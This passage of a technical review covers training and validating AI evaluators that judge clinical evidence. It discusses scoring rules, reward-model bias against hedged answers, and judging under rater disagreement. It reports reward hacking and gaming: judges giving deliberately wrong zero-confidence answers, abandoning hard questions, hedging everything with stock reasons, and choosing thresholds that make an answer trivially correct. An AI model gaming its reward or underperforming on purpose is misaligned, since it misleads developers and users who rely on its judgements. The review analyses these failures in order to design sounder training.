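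Training can also get stuck at the other extreme, where the model almost never answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that the reward gradient on the decision to answer is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the model's current chance of answering, so it approaches zero as π does. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's gradient shrinks by the same factor, leaving little to make the model start answering again.

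### When "uncertain" is the answer

A more basic problem with using these rules for an evaluator is that they treat uncertainty as declining to answer. In case B, "uncertain effect" is the correct report, so an evaluator that gives it should get as much reward as one that correctly reports a benefit. If the rule counts "uncertain" as an abstention, the evaluator scores 0, the same as for a blank page.

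The rule also does not penalize a false report of "uncertain". Suppose an evaluator reads evidence like case A's and gives a 70% probability to "little or no effect" and 30% to "uncertain effect". At τ = 0.75, reporting little or no effect loses 0.05 on average, so the evaluator scores better by reporting uncertainty, even though that report is probably wrong. Raising τ to prevent overcommitment makes this error more common.

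The fix is to score "uncertain effect", "conflicting evidence" and "insufficient data" like any other verdict, and to keep abstention as a separate option worth 0. In the example above, reporting "uncertain effect" would then lose 0.45 on average, so the evaluator would do best to abstain, which correctly signals doubt about its own reading. In case B, an evaluator that was 99% confident in "uncertain effect" would earn 0.24 on average for reporting it.

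Some existing tests already work this way. Kalai and colleagues mention a benchmark for social bias with questions such as which of two people seen running from an explosion planted the bomb, where the answer marked correct is that nobody can tell. But they acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes that benchmarks score those three outcomes separately, but leaves open how to score a partial answer when the available information doesn't justify a full one. Many reports on weak evidence are partial answers of this kind.

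Wei and colleagues tried giving full credit for "I don't know". They sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave +1 for abstaining if none of them was correct. Adding this to the three-way reward made the results slightly worse. They suggest that the labels went out of date, because the model kept learning while the list of questions it couldn't answer stayed fixed. This shouldn't discourage anyone from rewarding "uncertain effect", since that label describes the studies and stays correct however much the evaluator learns, at least until someone publishes a new trial.

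### Scoring a probability for every report

Under the threshold rule, an evaluator makes the same choice at 76% confidence as at 99%, so training does little to teach it the difference. A developer can get more training signal from each label by asking the evaluator for a probability for every possible report. Six classes cover the direction of the effect: benefit, harm, little or no effect, uncertain effect, conflicting evidence and insufficient data. The evaluator can give separate probabilities for the certainty level, scored in the same way, so that case C can count as a benefit with low certainty.

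The developer then needs a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the evaluator gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Let q<sub>k</sub> be the probability the evaluator gives to class k, and let y<sub>k</sub> be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The two standard rules, both written as losses so that lower is better, are

Brier score = Σ (q<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>)²

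log score = −ln(q for the correct class)

If the evaluator states probabilities q<sub>k</sub> and the true probabilities are p<sub>k</sub>, the expected Brier score is Σ(q<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)² + Σp<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>). Only the first sum depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

Take an evaluator that gives 70% to "uncertain effect", 10% to "little or no effect" and 5% to each of the other four classes. In case B, its Brier score is 0.3² + 0.1² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.11, and its log score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. A second evaluator gives 85% to "little or no effect", 5% each to "uncertain effect" and "benefit", 2% each to "harm" and "conflicting evidence", and 1% to "insufficient data". If each evaluator gave the same probabilities in both cases, the scores would be:

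| Evaluator | Case A, Brier | Case A, log | Case B, Brier | Case B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leans to "uncertain effect" | 1.31 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Always leans to "little or no effect" | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.63 | 3.00 |
| Gives every class one sixth | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| Tells the two cases apart | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Hedging on everything costs almost as much as never hedging, and only the evaluator that reads the intervals does well in both cases.

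The two rules differ most when the evaluator is confidently wrong. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but the log score has no upper limit. It is 6.9 if the correct class got a probability of 0.001, and 13.8 if it got one in a million. Neither rule reflects which mistakes matter more. A developer who considers overcommitment three times as bad as false uncertainty can apply that ratio after training, when choosing which report to show. If the evaluator puts 55% on "little or no effect" and 40% on "uncertain effect", the expected loss is 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 for the first report and 0.55 for the second, so the system should report an uncertain effect. Because the ratio isn't used in training, the developer can change it later without retraining.

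A working model of this type exists, but nobody has trained it on clinical evidence. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a small model, built for the company FLock.io and trained on a mixture of the two scores, that returns a probability for each option the user lists. On 68 questions about local geometry, it was 94.1% accurate, with a Brier score of 0.042. Jev, one of the decision models that Demir tested on court cases, scored 76.5% and 0.133. But FLock.io's model answers in a single step, without working anything out in text, and got only 56% on multi-step arithmetic, where larger models got at least 98%. An evaluator built this way would need ordinary code to compare the interval with the minimal important difference (MID).

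Cheng and colleagues also added the option "none of the above" to some training questions and removed the correct answer from only some of those, so that the option's presence didn't reveal whether it was correct. For the same reason, a developer should offer all six report classes on every question. If "conflicting evidence" were offered only when the trials conflicted, the evaluator could learn to choose it whenever it was listed, without considering the trials.

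### When a model gains by being wrong

An LLM judge that reasons in text usually gives one answer and one confidence figure. One could reward such a judge for calibration alone, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. If c is the stated confidence, the reward would be −(c − 1)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one.

A judge can exploit this reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, the highest possible. A judge that gives its best answer, with a 70% chance of being right, and reports 70% confidence scores −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21 on average.

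Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with passages to read. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed some of the passages. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

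| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 95.4% | 53.1% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Calibration only | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 if correct, plus calibration | 95.3% | 51.1% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| 1 if correct, plus calibration counted twice | 95.3% | 0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |

Accuracy collapsed when the reward was calibration alone, and also when Tan and colleagues used the log score. Adding one point for a correct answer fixed this. If the judge states its true chance of being right, p, the calibration part subtracts p(1 − p) on average and the extra point adds p. The total is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the judge does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, while a deliberately wrong answer (p = 0) still scores 0.

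If calibration counts twice, as in the last row of the table, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The judge then gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues saw it answer "Unknown" with zero confidence, and on modified HotpotQA it did so disproportionately on the hard questions. This failure would be easy to miss in an evaluator because its overall accuracy might look acceptable even if it abandoned the questions with mixed evidence.

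Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that their combined reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with none, one or both of the relevant passages removed. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when they rewarded correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the gap only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

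This reward can also be derived from the threshold rule. Suppose a judge states confidence c and the developer applies every threshold τ from 0 to 1, counting the judge as having answered whenever τ is below c. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one loses c²/2. Doubling these amounts gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which are Damani and colleagues' rewards for correct and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

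Removing passages is the closest these experiments came to testing weak evidence, but it differs from what an evaluator faces. The expected answer stayed the same after the passages were removed, so a model that wrote "the passages don't say" would have been marked wrong. The training therefore taught the model to guess with low confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should do that or report "not enough information" with full confidence. An evaluator of evidence should do the second, because people who quote "reduces admissions, confidence 5%" are likely to leave out the confidence.

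Scoring probabilities over six fixed classes avoids the trap without an extra point for correctness. An evaluator can sabotage its own answer, but it can't change which class the experts chose, so it can only improve its score by putting more probability on that class. This only works if the developer fixes the question beforehand. If the evaluator can choose the MID, for example, it can pick one so large that "little or no effect" is nearly always correct, and then report that answer with high confidence.

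### Rare and unreliable labels

The labels "uncertain effect" and "conflicting evidence" may be rare in the training data. On AVeriTeC's development set, an evaluator that never reported a conflict would lose only 7.6 points of accuracy. A proper scoring rule helps somewhat, since it rewards an evaluator for giving conflicting claims a 30% chance of being conflicting instead of the 7.6% average. But the evaluator may still see too few examples to learn what a conflict looks like.

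The usual remedy for a rare class is to include more of its cases in training or give them more weight, which distorts the probabilities. Suppose "uncertain effect" makes up half of the training cases but only 10% of the cases in use. To correct for this, the developer multiplies each class's probability by its share in use divided by its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the evaluator gives 60% to "uncertain effect" and 40% to everything else, the multiplication gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the corrected probability of "uncertain effect" is 0.12/0.84, or 14%. Without this correction, the evaluator would report far too much uncertainty. The calculation assumes that uncertain cases look the same in training and in use.

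Reinforcement learning makes a rarely used label harder to learn because it can reward only what the model writes. If an evaluator writes "uncertain effect" in one response out of 200, a group of eight responses will include it only about 4% of the time. The models in MedEvidence avoided this label so consistently that many training questions might never produce it. Training the class probabilities directly avoids the problem, especially with the log score. Its gradient on the correct class is largest when the evaluator has given that class almost no probability, while the Brier score's gradient nearly vanishes there. That is a good reason to mix the two, as Cheng and colleagues do.

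Another option is to show the judge well-written examples before reinforcement learning begins, but this can reduce its accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, a warm-up with 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved the model's calibration on other subjects but lowered its accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A developer can generate examples for some rare labels. Changing the width of an interval turns case A into case B, and a program can work out the new label from the interval and the MID. The developer can make any number of matched pairs this way without using expert time, but they teach only the part of the job that code already does well. Expert time is better used on rare cases that need judgement, such as trials that conflict for a reason a reader might be able to identify.

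Errors in the labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose loose wording by reviewers leads an answer key to record 40% of results like case B as "no difference", an error that MedEvidence's key also contains. An evaluator that reads every interval correctly would then match the key on only 60% of these results. Under the threshold rule at τ = 0.75, it would learn to abstain on all of them. Under a proper scoring rule, it would learn to put 40% on "little or no effect", a probability that reflects how often the reviewers used loose wording. More training on the same key would only make the evaluator better at predicting these errors, so the developer has to correct the labels, starting with those that depend on how the reviewers phrased a null result.

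Automatic grading also introduces errors. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer. They then reviewed 150 responses, including 62 that this method had marked wrong, and judged 40 of the 62 to be correct. They chose the sample to cover particular kinds of response, so it doesn't show the overall error rate. But a model trained on a reward with many such errors learns to abstain on questions it can answer. Fixed report classes are also useful here because they make matching easy. If raters disagree, the share who chose each class can replace the 1 and 0s in the Brier score.

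### Whether the training carries over to new subjects

None of these experiments trained a model on studies that were inconclusive or in conflict. Nearly all used factual or mathematical questions, which have a correct answer whether or not the model finds it. The experiments are good evidence about how models respond to a reward, but weaker evidence that an evaluator trained on studies of heart drugs would correctly judge trials of class sizes.

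Even between sets of factual questions, results are mixed. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration gap of 0.03 on the kind of questions it was trained on and 0.21 on six other sets, still much better than the 0.46 of the model trained on correctness alone. Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and reduced errors on three others and on school mathematics.

Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate model that learned which answers to show. On the quiz questions it was trained for, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it still did better than the original filter on average, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, and under the threshold rule it scored lower than a system that never answered. Terven and colleagues had set its confidence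 scale on the first set and did not adjust it for the second.

Cheng and colleagues report the clearest failure. After a second round of training aimed at five kinds of task, their model improved on all five but on none of the other 13.

A developer should therefore leave at least one subject, such as education or nutrition, out of training and measure overcommitment and false uncertainty on it separately. If the evaluator ranks cases sensibly in that subject but states the wrong probabilities, a few hundred labelled cases may be enough to recalibrate it. If it can't tell cases like A and B apart, recalibration won't help, and it will need training examples from that subject.

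## Correcting reward models that mark down hedged answers

Policy models can learn an evaluator's errors, and one common error in reward models is giving lower scores to hedged answers.

### How the bias reaches the policy model

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances a high reward against drifting away from the original model:

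new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from its original behavior. Suppose a model asked about case B originally writes "too small to tell" half the time and "no effect" the other half, and the reward model scores "no effect" one point higher. With β = 0.5, the odds of "no effect" rise by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and the accurate answer, "too small to tell", falls from 50% to about 12%. Real training may produce a smaller shift, but it pushes in the same direction.

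Only the difference in score between answers to the same question matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. The bias can also affect users even when no model is trained on the scores. If a developer generates several answers and shows only the one with the highest score, users will see "no effect" every time.

### Evidence of the bias

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, using 30 phrasings that language models often produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Marking down doubt about a capital city isn't clearly a mistake, since the answer is easy to look up. But a policy model trained on such scores could learn to avoid hedging on harder questions too.

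The bias probably comes partly from the people whose preferences the reward model learned. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets behind this model and found that annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than emphatic ones. The comparison doesn't control for whether the texts were correct, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers.

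The policy models showed a matching change. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the original models hedged more often than they used emphatic language, while versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding either a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence rating to identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, whether the answer was good or bad.

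Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first trained the reward model further on answers with high and low confidence ratings, so that high confidence raised the score of a good answer and lowered the score of a bad one. On school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the repaired reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The second repair leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence rating before scoring the answer, then compares the score with a running average. If the score is one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it is one point below average, these adjustments are reversed.

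These repairs improve how a model states its confidence in an answer, but they still depend on the reward model scoring good answers highly. If the reward model gave "uncertain effect" a low score in case B, the policy model would learn to report it with low confidence, or not at all.

Recent models still give users little warning of their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with key information missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. The study didn't test what caused this pattern.

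### Removing the hedging direction

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias against hedged answers in five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model and the one then leading the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. The study used questions from four datasets and compared the models' scores for "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

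When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from about 73% to 46%, so the model scored the plain wrong answer higher more than half the time. All five models also generally scored a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop in accuracy, but its accuracy was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

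Fein and colleagues then repaired the models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the score from it. The repair works as follows:

1. Take many pairs of answers with the same question and content, one hedged and one plain, and record the activation for each.
2. Average the activations of the hedged answers, average those of the plain answers, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that separates hedged from plain answers.
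3. For a new answer with activation h, calculate p·h, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction.
4. Remove that part, leaving h − (p·h)p, and calculate the score from what remains.

Suppose the reward model's score is a weighted sum that deducts 1.5 points for each unit along p. A hedged answer at 2 then loses 3 points and a plain answer at −1 gains 1.5, a gap of 4.5 points. After the repair, p contributes nothing to either score, and any remaining difference comes from other features of the answers.

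The table shows averages over the four datasets, before and after the repair. The last column covers only questions where the reward model ranked the plain correct answer above the wrong ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Plain correct answer beats hedged correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% |
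| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% |

The penalty for hedging nearly disappeared, and four of the five models now usually scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. But the last column shows that even when a model could identify the correct answer, it now scored the needlessly hedged version above the plain one in roughly 30% to 40% of cases.

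The repair did little harm to the models' general ability to rank responses. Fein and colleagues report an average accuracy on RewardBench 2 of 70.1% both before and after, although their figures for individual models average about 69.8% afterwards. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, while the other four models changed by 0.6 points or less. In 257 cases, a repaired model preferred a different response from the original model. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, averaging 3.29 for the newly preferred responses and 2.40 for the others. The repair therefore also affects how models rank ordinary responses, but this doesn't show that the extra uncertainty was justified.

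### Limits of the repair

Ranking accuracy can miss changes that matter in training. In one Skywork model, the average score gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. Dividing all rewards by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four in the formula above, so a policy model would learn much less from the repaired scores unless the developer also lowered β.

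Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues applied a similar repair to the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had picked the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which was initially better calibrated, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component left that model's correlation unchanged, so developers would need to tune how much they remove for each reward model.

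Nobody trained a policy model with the repaired hedging scores, but Lamparth and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty. This suggests that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful repair from one that replaces one bias with another. A developer who removes the penalty for hedging should therefore train a policy model and check its answers for changes in accuracy, length and flattery as well as hedging.

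Another limit is that the direction was defined using the phrase "I'm not entirely sary", which expresses doubt about one's own answer. "The trials are too small to tell" is a confident statement about evidence, so the repair may not affect its score at all. This would be easy to test with pairs of answers to questions like case B.

### When "uncertain" should rank first

Fein and colleagues compare reward models with an ideal ranking of answers, from best to worst: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, plain wrong. This ranking is sensible for a question with a known answer, at least if the model answering it can be expected to know, because a direct answer is more useful than a needlessly hesitant one and a warning makes an error less harmful.

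But the ordering leaves out the best answer to case B, "The trials are too small to tell." This answer correctly describes the evidence rather than hedging a claim about the treatment's effect, so it should rank first. "I'm not sure, but I think it reduces admissions" should rank lower, because it still favours a direction that the trials don't support. Nobody knows whether the treatment reduces admissions, so nobody can label "it reduces admissions" correct or wrong. If a later trial found a benefit, the ordering would put that claim first, even though the model had only guessed.

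Removing the hedging direction can't produce this ranking. An evaluator needs to reward a statement of uncertainty in case B and penalise the same statement in case A, but the repair aims to stop the wording from affecting the score in either case. Further training on matched pairs might work better. The developer would mark "too small to tell" as the better answer for case B and "little or no difference" as the better answer for case A. Leng and colleagues similarly attached both high and low confidence to good and bad answers, but this approach is untested on studies with uncertain results.

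### A reward table for mixed evidence

A more direct approach is to reward an answer according to how well its claim fits the evidence. The evaluator first reports what the studies support, in separate fields as described earlier. It then identifies what the answer claims and looks up the reward. For cases A, B and C, the table could be:

| What the answer claims | A: little or no effect | B: uncertain effect | C: possible benefit, weak evidence |
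|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces admissions | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| It may reduce admissions, but the trials are open to bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| It makes little or no difference | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Its effect is uncertain | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

No experiment has tested these proposed numbers. An answer earns 1 when its claim matches the evidence and loses 1 for a definite claim that the evidence doesn't support. In case C, "it reduces admissions" loses only 0.5 because it gets the direction right but overstates the certainty. "Its effect is uncertain" earns 0 because it is cautious but omits that the trials point towards a benefit.

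Adding "I'm not sure, but" to a claim shouldn't change its reward. Otherwise, a policy model could write "I'm not sure, but it makes no difference" in case B and avoid part of the penalty for overcommitment.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) has already used rewards of this kind to train a medical model. In one example, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The scoring criteria subtract 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and add 7 for discussing the trials while acknowledging that their results are uncertain. The original model made the false claim, while the trained model avoided it and earned the 7 points. This is only one example, but it suggests that training can reward appropriate doubt if the criteria describe the evidence. Writing separate criteria for every question takes a lot of work, whereas the table needs only a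 report on the evidence.

### A policy model that hedges everything

A policy model might learn to give one safe answer more easily than it learns to read studies. With equal numbers of cases A, B and C, always answering "its effect is uncertain" gets an average reward of (−0.5 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.17 per question. The other fixed answers average less: 0 for always blaming bias, −0.33 for always reporting little or no difference, and −0.83 for always claiming a benefit.

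A model that hedges every answer can score as well as one that tries to read the evidence. Hedging everything averages 0.17, and so does a model that is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. A model that always reads the evidence correctly averages 1, so learning to tell the cases apart still raises the reward a lot, but a weak model may not get that far.

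Requiring a specific reason lowers the reward for hedging. Suppose "its effect is uncertain" scores 1 in case B only if the answer gives a reason that fits, and 0 if it gives none. A false reason lowers the score by a further 0.5 in every case. If the reason given is that the trials were small, a program can check it by comparing the interval with the minimal important difference (MID). The reason fits case B but is false in case A, where the whole interval lies inside the MID. In case C it is partly true, because the interval crosses the MID, so nothing further is deducted.

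Including more settled questions also helps. If the questions that don't resemble case A are split evenly between cases B and C, a model that hedges everything earns:

| Share of questions like case A | No reason required | Reason required, none given | Reason required, always "the trials are too small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| One third | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

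Requiring a reason is enough to stop a model from gaining reward by empty hedging, but the model can memorise a stock reason. Hedging with a stock reason still earns 0.35 when only 10% of the questions are settled. A developer who builds a training set to correct overcommitment could easily end up with such a mix, because uncertain cases are the ones the model gets wrong.

The settled questions also need variety. If they all resemble case A and make up 70% of the set, always answering "little or no difference" earns 0.40, and the developer would have replaced blanket hedging with the original fault of defaulting to a verdict. The set should therefore include clear benefits and clear harms, and the uncertain cases should be uncertain for different reasons, so that no stock reason fits most of them.

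*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also gives more credit for specific reasons. On its five-point scale, a generic hedge such as advice to see a doctor scores 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. A score of 5 requires separating established conclusions from unresolved ones and explaining what causes the uncertainty. As a training reward, though, 2 points for a generic hedge might be too many if a wrong answer scored only 1.

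No experiment has tested blanket hedging on reports of evidence, and the closest results concern abstention. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy and hard factual questions, penalizing wrong answers and giving 0 for declining. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of choosing to answer a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though it still answered them correctly 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The model had evidently learned from the hard questions to decline the easy ones.

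The reward table should make this less likely, because hedging on case A loses 0.5, whereas declining in that experiment had no penalty. But the habit could spread from uncertain questions to settled ones, particularly early in training, when the model can't yet tell them apart.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a related problem in image captioning. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, training produced shorter captions with fewer false details but more missing ones. The paper's alternative compares individual claims with the image, counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim, and lowers the reward when a caption uses more than a set number of vague phrases. Checking individual claims should work for medical evidence too, but limiting vague phrases could penalise a correct answer to case B. The paper also warns that models may learn to hedge in ways its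 detector misses. A model trained to give reasons for uncertainty could similarly learn to invent flaws in the trials, and a program can't check a claim about bias as easily as one about an interval.

Developers shouldn't rely on the average reward to detect blanket hedging. In the abstention experiments, the average reward rose while the model stopped answering, because declining scored better than getting hard questions wrong. Regular tests on settled questions kept out of training would reveal the problem, since the policy model would more often claim to be uncertain about them.

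## Validating the evaluator when experts disagree

Settled questions can show whether a policy model hedges on everything. A developer also needs them, along with uncertain questions, to test the finished evaluator. The test produces several measures, and different evaluators can score best on different ones. Experts will also disagree about the right answer to some questions.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of questions

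Suppose a test has 200 results whose correct labels are undisputed. The evidence shows a benefit or a harm in 100 of them, shows little or no effect in 50, and leaves the effect uncertain in 50. Evaluator 1 never reports uncertainty and labels 90, 45 and 0 results correctly in the three groups. Evaluator 2 labels 75, 32 and 45 correctly, and it wrongly reports uncertainty for 35 of the 150 results in the first two groups.

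| Measure | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 76% |
| Recall, benefit or harm | 90% | 75% |
| Recall, little or no effect | 90% | 64% |
| Recall, uncertain effect | 0% | 90% |
| Overcommitment (definite verdicts on the 50 uncertain results) | 100% | 10% |
| False uncertainty (reports of uncertainty on the 150 settled results) | 0% | 23% |
| Coverage (definite verdicts as a share of all results) | 100% | 60% |
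| Error among definite verdicts | 32.5% | 10.8% |

Evaluator 2 has the higher accuracy, but only because a quarter of the test questions have uncertain results. If 5% of questions in actual use were uncertain, Evaluator 1 would be right on 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of them, and Evaluator 2 on 0.95 × 71.3% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 72%. Only about one in six of Evaluator 2's reports of uncertainty would then be warranted. The two evaluators would be equally accurate if about 17% of questions were uncertain.

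Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to choose between the evaluators, and Evaluator 1 isn't necessarily better even when 5% of results are uncertain. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give 50 definite verdicts on uncertain results and 95 wrong verdicts on settled ones. Evaluator 2 would make about 5 and 51 of these errors, plus 222 needless reports of uncertainty. If all errors count equally, Evaluator 1 is better because it makes 145 errors to Evaluator 2's 277 or so. If an unsupported or wrong verdict is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless "uncertain", Evaluator 2 is better. The developer has to state how much worse such a verdict is, preferably before seeing the scores.

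The error rate among definite verdicts has a different weakness, because an evaluator can usually lower it by giving fewer of them. A fairer comparison would make Evaluator 1 withhold its 80 least confident verdicts, so that both evaluators give 120. Evaluator 1 would then match Evaluator 2's 13 errors only if the withheld verdicts included 52 of its 65 errors. Plotting error against coverage at many confidence thresholds shows whether an evaluator's confidence identifies its errors that well. For the withheld cases, the plot doesn't distinguish a correct report of uncertainty from no answer, so recall for "uncertain effect" has to appear next to it.

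With more than three labels, lower recall also no longer always means more overcommitment. The panel in Xu's fact-checking study, for example, labeled six conflicting claims "insufficient", which is an error but a less harmful one than picking a side.

A single test set may not rank evaluators reliably. Of the four judges that Xu tested individually, gpt-oss-120b had the highest overcommitment rate on the conflicting claims from AVeriTeC (48%) but the lowest on those from VitaminC-Mixed (24%). Small classes also make rankings less certain. Evaluator 2's overcommitment rate of 10% comes from five errors in 50, and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

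### When more than one label is defensible

All these figures assume that every result has one correct label. Experts often disagree about certainty ratings, sometimes with good reasons on both sides. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers ignore this. The usual method is forced choice, in which each rater picks one label and the most common pick becomes the answer key. The alternative is a response set, in which each rater marks every label they consider reasonable.

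The blood pressure trials discussed earlier are a good candidate because their interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. One rater could defend "little or no effect" with low certainty and another "uncertain effect". Suppose ten raters label two such results. On the first, all ten consider both labels reasonable, but seven pick "little or no effect" because they must choose one. On the second, seven consider only "little or no effect" reasonable and three consider only "uncertain effect" reasonable. Forced choice produces a seven-to-three split both times, but an evaluator that answers "uncertain effect" contradicts none of the raters on the first result and seven of them on the second.

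Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters never make mistakes, their response sets can be recovered from forced choices only when every possible set has its own option. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it also offers "maybe" for raters who accept both answers. Here, though, raters could easily mistake an option meaning "either label is defensible" for "uncertain effect", so it is simpler to let them tick several boxes.

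Forced choice can also make the worse evaluator score higher. Suppose that on 40 of 100 results, all raters accept both "little or no effect" and "uncertain effect", but most pick "little or no effect" when they must choose. Evaluator P also picks "little or no effect" on those 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Evaluator Q answers "uncertain effect" on the 40 and gets 55 of the other 60 right. Against the majority's picks, P scores 85% and Q scores 55%, because P breaks ties the same way most raters do. Against the response sets, which include both labels for those 40 results, P still scores 85%, but Q scores 95%.

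Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks and found that judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The typical loss may be much smaller.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how such a loss arises. It compares five models that rated online comments for toxicity. The human raters had to choose a single label, so the researchers varied the share of those not choosing "toxic" who were assumed to find that label acceptable too. They then measured how often each model would agree with the raters on whether to remove a comment. When the assumed share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that agreed best with the majority, also agreed best on removal. At 30%, it agreed with the raters on removal for 55% of comments, while Mistral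 Small did so for 84%. The data couldn't show which assumption was true. Mistral Small's score also rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share went from zero to 40%, presumably because it called nearly everything toxic, so the comparison illustrates the problem more than it measures its size.

The same paper's simulations suggest how to spend a labelling budget. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. When raters had a separate option for every possible response set, one rating per item worked as well as three without those options.

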